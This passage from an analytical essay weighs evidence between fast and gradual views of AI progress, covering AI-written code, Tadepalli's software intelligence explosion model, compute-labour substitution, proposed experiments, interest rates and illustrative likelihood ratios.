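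The gradual reading predicts that agents will keep doing much worse at open-ended research than at problems with checkable answers. Researchers could check this by repeating the test from Kirgis and colleagues with each new generation of AI. But the "yet" in the essay's title leaves open how long the gap will last, so success at open-ended research in a year or two wouldn't clearly contradict the gradual reading. The fast reading has the same weakness until someone states how soon skill in mathematics should carry over to AI research.

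### Code written by AI

In a securities filing that Infobae covered in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Willison (2026) describes a similar shift to coding agents at OpenAI. These figures might suggest that AI has nearly automated the work of AI companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published by AI as Normal Technology in June 2026. They compare software development to a sandwich in which people decide what to build, people or AI write the code, and people test the result and take responsibility for it. They argue that AI has compressed the middle layer, but the outer two still need people who understand the business and the software.

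They cite a review of earlier studies in which developers spent 9% to 61% of their time coding. By the formula for partial automation, instant coding would make a developer 1.1 times as fast at the low end and about 2.6 times as fast at the high end. They also cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. The same formula gives a 30% gain from eightfold faster coding if coding is about 26% of the work, which is within the range from the earlier studies. This is a rough check, since eight times as many lines may not be eight times as much useful code.

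Workers' own estimates are higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor result. METR doubts even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains. Of seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold, METR could inspect the public work of two and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

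The AI 2027 team doesn't treat the share of AI-written code as a measure of research speed either. When Anthropic's staff reported a median coding uplift of 2, the AI Futures Project noted that the uplift for AI research as a whole would be much lower, because experiments also need computing power. Its scenario had a research uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which is surprisingly close to the scenario's figure, although METR measured gains in capability, not research speed. Supporters of the fast view can say that the predicted acceleration has begun, and supporters of the gradual view can reply that 45 times as much code produced only about twice the progress. Both statements are accurate, but neither shows what will happen when AI takes over more of the remaining work.

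Kapoor and Narayanan predict no mass layoffs of software engineers, and think demand for them may even grow as software gets cheaper. They cite a Federal Reserve study in which employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. In New York, companies that file notice of mass layoffs must state whether AI was a reason, and by late May 2026 only one company had said it was, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to report AI as a cause, so the employment figures are better evidence.

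Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be hard to refute. They write that when AI can take over a decision, human decision-making moves up to harder questions, and that this process has no ceiling. Someone could then explain any amount of automation by saying that human decision-making had moved up again. A takeoff threshold that is always higher than the present level of automation has the same fault. Their forecast about jobs is better, because it could turn out to be wrong. If software companies cut most of their engineers and went on releasing more and better software, Narayanan and Kapoor could not explain it by pointing out that writing code was never the bottleneck.

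## Observations that the two views give different probabilities

An observation distinguishes the two views if it gives evidence about a mechanism that one view requires and the other rules out, and if other possible causes are held fixed.

The fast view is right only if AI speeds up AI research so strongly that the acceleration sustains itself. Reports that AI helps with AI research are not enough to show this, because both camps accept that it helps and disagree about how strong the feedback is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reports that AI already accelerates the company's AI development, but adds that AI can't yet build its own successor unaided and may never do so. METR (2026) noted in July that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback and others only for growth that no longer needs people. METR considers the most uncertain link in this feedback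 to be how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress.

### Why faster progress is not enough

Suppose strong feedback has a probability of 70% under the fast view and 10% under the gradual view, and always speeds up AI progress. Without strong feedback, extra spending on computing power and staff speeds up progress 60% of the time. A speed-up then has a probability of 88% under the fast view and 64% under the gradual view, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. If computing power and staff had kept growing at their old rates, so that only feedback could explain the speed-up, the ratio would be 7.

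A fall in the doubling time of time horizons could easily have causes other than feedback from AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the computing power used to train leading models 4.5-fold. It also includes an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons came from better software and the rest from computing power. If computing power began to grow 10-fold a year while software improved at its old pace, the doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 102 without any feedback from AI.

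Companies won't hold their spending constant, so analysts have to account for changes in it. That requires data on staff, computing power and algorithmic progress over the same period. METR thinks the companies could release much more of this data than they do.

### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

Tadepalli's model of a software intelligence explosion shows which measurements would matter most. Such an explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with computing hardware and human researchers held fixed. In the model, AI progress helps research by increasing capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

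Most earlier models combine the number and ability of researchers into one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

Take a company with 1,000 human researchers, whose AI supplies as much labour as another 1,000. If the AI learns more tasks but never becomes more efficient, it has to spread the same labour over more tasks, and the total never exceeds 2,000 researchers. If it becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the human tasks hold it back:

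maximum research = human researchers / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here f is the automated share and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the company can never do more research than about 5,900 people could, however efficient its AI becomes.

An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli expresses this as two returns, which must both be above 1:

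efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research staff

capability return = (k × s × growth rate of the time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research staff)

Here, s is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from software, and k describes how research work is spread across short and long tasks. At the central k value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. An efficiency return of 1 means efficiency doubles each time total past research doubles.

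Tadepalli estimated the inputs from recent data, then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. In another 37% only efficiency prevented an explosion, in 7% only capability did, and in 7% both did. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate that probability precisely.

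### Why efficiency matters most

Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. Knowing only the growth rate of the time horizon, which forecasters watch closely, would remove almost none. The capability return is usually far enough above 1 that somewhat faster or slower growth in the time horizon doesn't change whether an explosion occurs, but a fall of about 6% in the efficiency return would rule one out.

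Existing estimates of efficiency progress also differ greatly. Tadepalli combines four of them, and the last column of the table shows the efficiency return each would give by itself.

| What the estimate measures | Improvement per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to run AI at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
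| Computing power needed to train image classifiers to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on the scale of training | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the science-test estimate half of the total weight because it most closely matches the input the model requires, although it relies on a few publicly available models over a short period. With equal weights, the central efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to 0.92, just below the threshold. The price of a fixed AI capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but this doesn't settle whether the return is above the threshold, because part of the drop comes from cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and companies spending more on training to make models cheaper to run.

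A better measurement of how fast efficiency improves could be quite informative. In the slowest fifth of simulations, where efficiency improved less than about 1.9-fold a year, none had an explosion. In the fastest fifth, where it improved more than about 3.6-fold a year, 85% did. A rate in the fastest fifth is about six times as likely in a simulation with an explosion as in one without.

The ratio between the two views is lower because an explosion in AI methods wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, which is about products and diffusion. If the explosion is possible in 90% of the fast view's versions and 30% of the gradual view's, efficiency progress above 3.6-fold a year would be about twice as likely under the fast view as under the gradual view.

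Tadepalli acknowledges several limits:

- The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments.
- The data come from different periods. Growth in staff is measured mostly since late 2022, but the science-test estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025.
- AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.
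- People always keep some of the tasks, so the model can't describe what happens after full automation.

The estimated capability return of 3.45 is also uncertain. The estimate of k relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Using the lowest plausible value of either k or σ alone would keep the return above 1, but using both would lower it to about 0.5.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

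The missing computing power for experiments could change the answer completely. If labour can't replace it, a million AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared each company's computing power per employee with the price of computing power relative to wages.

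Whitfill and Wu estimated another elasticity of substitution, between labour and computing power. If it is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as research is productive enough. If it is below 1, computing power eventually limits research, and an explosion would require software improvements to get easier as software gets better. But if improvements did get easier, a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

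The two calculations gave opposite answers. Measuring research computing power directly gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour a very good substitute for computing power. Counting how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

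An invented example shows how the same history can support both. The price of computing power falls to a tenth of its old level relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much per researcher. This looks like strong substitution, with an elasticity of 2. But the company's largest models have also become 100 times as big, so each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before. That number has stayed the same while the cost of each experiment has risen tenfold relative to wages, which suggests an elasticity of 0.

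Whitfill and Wu don't know which calculation is right. The direct one uses better data, but if it were correct, taking the size of the largest models into account should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. The other calculation has a serious weakness because they had no yearly figures for research computing power and assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

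The exact elasticity matters even when it is below 1. Forethought calculates that unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, assuming an elasticity of about 0.83. If the elasticity were near zero, they would hardly speed it up at all.

### An experiment that could settle it

The two explanations are hard to separate using company records because wages, computing power and model size all changed together. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much they can still discover. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones.

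AI agents make a stronger test possible, because a company can vary the number of agents far more than the number of staff. It could randomly assign each team 10 or 1,000 agents and a small or large computing budget for experiments. Every team would try to reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level, and the company would test the results on a much larger model. Labour could replace computing power if 1,000 agents with a small budget did nearly as well as teams with a large one, but not if they did no better than 10 agents with the same small budget.

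The company should then repeat the experiment with a larger target model and the same budgets. If the extra agents stopped helping, the calculation based on full-size experiments would be more accurate.

Only a few companies have enough computing power for this kind of experiment, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments alone will settle the debate. The result would apply only to the agents tested, and better agents might choose experiments more carefully. Still, we would probably learn more about feedback in AI research from one such experiment than from several more years of benchmark scores.

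### Learning, remaining tasks and delays

A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post preferred to study what stops AI from doing real research work, such as its need for large amounts of data and its inability to keep learning on the job. These limits are good candidates for telling the two views apart because strong AGI, by definition, learns new things faster than people, while the gradual view expects AI to need long experience in the real world, especially where no program can check the answers.

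An AI that learned several new office jobs as quickly as people would be strong evidence for the fast view, provided it had not seen similar work in training. To rule that out, researchers could invent each job after the training ended, with its own rules and exceptions. They would give the AI and some newly hired people the same 20 worked examples, and experienced supervisors would judge their work a month later without knowing who had done it. Better performance on familiar tasks would not be strong evidence, because sceptics of the fast view expect it too. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, expects many things that AI now does correctly 1% to 5% of the time to become 95% reliable within a few years.

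If no task in AI research still required people, that would be even stronger evidence, but it would come late. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers spend their time, how many a company employs, and what share of research spending goes to computing power instead of people. Each of these measures can mislead. For example, a company may employ fewer researchers because it has run out of money, and computing power may take a larger share because chips have become more expensive. A more reliable method is a trial, in which a company could let AI run some randomly chosen projects without people for three months and compare the results with those of ordinary projects.

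In Tadepalli's model, the human share of the work never reaches zero, and an explosion depends on how fast that share shrinks. At the central estimate, one doubling of the time horizon would reduce it from 20% to 8%, and another to about 3%. Observers could notice such a fall well before the last tasks disappeared if they used a fixed list of tasks. Anthropic has divided its research and development into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but Tadepalli notes that it has published only the totals.

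Observers could test the main claim of the gradual view by measuring the delay between when AI first does a task reliably and when most firms let it do the task unsupervised. They should compare tasks where mistakes are equally harmful, since firms are likely to automate tasks with less harmful mistakes first. If the typical delay for tasks with very harmful mistakes fell from ten years to one, that would be strong evidence against the gradual view. A delay that stayed at ten years would be weaker evidence against the fast view, because the feedback loop in that view runs inside AI companies.

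### Long-term interest rates

Financial markets might seem to offer an earlier signal. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Less saving pushes up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In a simple form:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

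The constant γ describes how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would add 28 percentage points to the interest rate. Stock prices are harder to interpret, because fast growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range. He concluded that investors aren't confident that 30% growth is coming soon, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect 5%. With γ at 1, 5% growth would raise rates by about 3 percentage points. Long-term rates had already risen by roughly that much since 2020, probably because of monetary policy.

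Interest rates reflect what investors believe, and investors can be wrong. In their original post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low rates that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. Rates add to the public evidence only if investors judge that evidence better than others do or know something others don't. Otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.

Recent research also casts doubt on the direction of the effect. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released AI models. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Compared with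 randomly chosen dates, the falls were statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release, but not within 30 once the test allowed for the number of bonds examined.

In the simplest model, this would mean that each release lowered investors' forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1. Other explanations allow investors to expect faster growth:

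- AI may enrich people who own shares while making others, who buy safe bonds, expect to be poorer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and so make its bonds more attractive, as *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues.

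*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that rates rose around the release of models that anyone can download, which makes the evidence even harder to interpret.

A rise in rates would also be hard to interpret. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around AI releases. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and the rest is unexplained.

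Investment data, by contrast, suggest that the managers and investors of large technology firms take a productivity boom seriously, though they could be wrong too. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending.

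For these reasons, ordinary interest rates are weak evidence against the fast view. A rise to 6% without a matching rise in government debt or inflation risk would be more informative, though economists would still disagree about what caused it.

### Illustrative likelihood ratios

The table gives each observation a probability of occurring by the end of 2029. The probabilities are illustrative guesses, and the gradual view's figures include the chance that the rival explanation accounts for the observation. The ratios shouldn't be multiplied together, because an AI that could learn unfamiliar jobs quickly would make several of the other observations more likely.

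If no AI has learned unfamiliar jobs as quickly as people by the end of 2029, the table's figures give a ratio of 50/95, or about 0.5, which would roughly halve the odds on the fast view. The observations with the highest ratios would mostly come late, so efficiency measurements and experiments with AI agents may be more useful to governments despite their lower ratios.

| Observation by the end of 2029 | Fast view | Gradual view | Ratio | Reason for the probabilities | Main rival explanation | How early |
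|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress speeds up again | 85% | 65% | 1.3 | Both views allow it while spending grows | More computing power and staff | Already visible |
| Software progress speeds up after allowing for computing power and staff | 50% | 10% | 5 | The fast view needs strong feedback, but it may come after 2029 | A single discovery | Early in an acceleration |
| Efficiency on fixed tasks improves more than 3.6-fold a year | 32% | 15% | 2.1 | Tadepalli's simulations, with an explosion possible in some versions of the gradual view | Gains on a few popular tests | Within a year, with company data |
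| An experiment shows that AI labour can replace computing power | 60% | 30% | 2 | It helps the fast view, but slow diffusion is compatible with it | Results that fail at larger scale | As soon as a company runs it |
| AI learns unfamiliar jobs as quickly as people | 50% | 5% | 10 | The gradual view expects AI to need long real-world experience | Similar work in the training data | Perhaps a year or two before full automation of research |
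| AI research continues at full speed without people | 40% | 3% | 13 | The fast view needs it eventually, and the gradual view expects human bottlenecks | Lower standards or hidden human work | Around the start of a takeoff |
| Firms hand over tasks with costly mistakes within a year of AI mastering them | 40% | 5% | 8 | It contradicts the gradual view's main claim, but the fast view doesn't require it | A crisis or a change in the law | Possibly only after a takeoff begins |
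| The 30-year real interest rate passes 6% | 12% | 4% | 3 | Investors may not notice in time, and AI may even lower rates | Government debt or inflation risk | Possibly years ahead |
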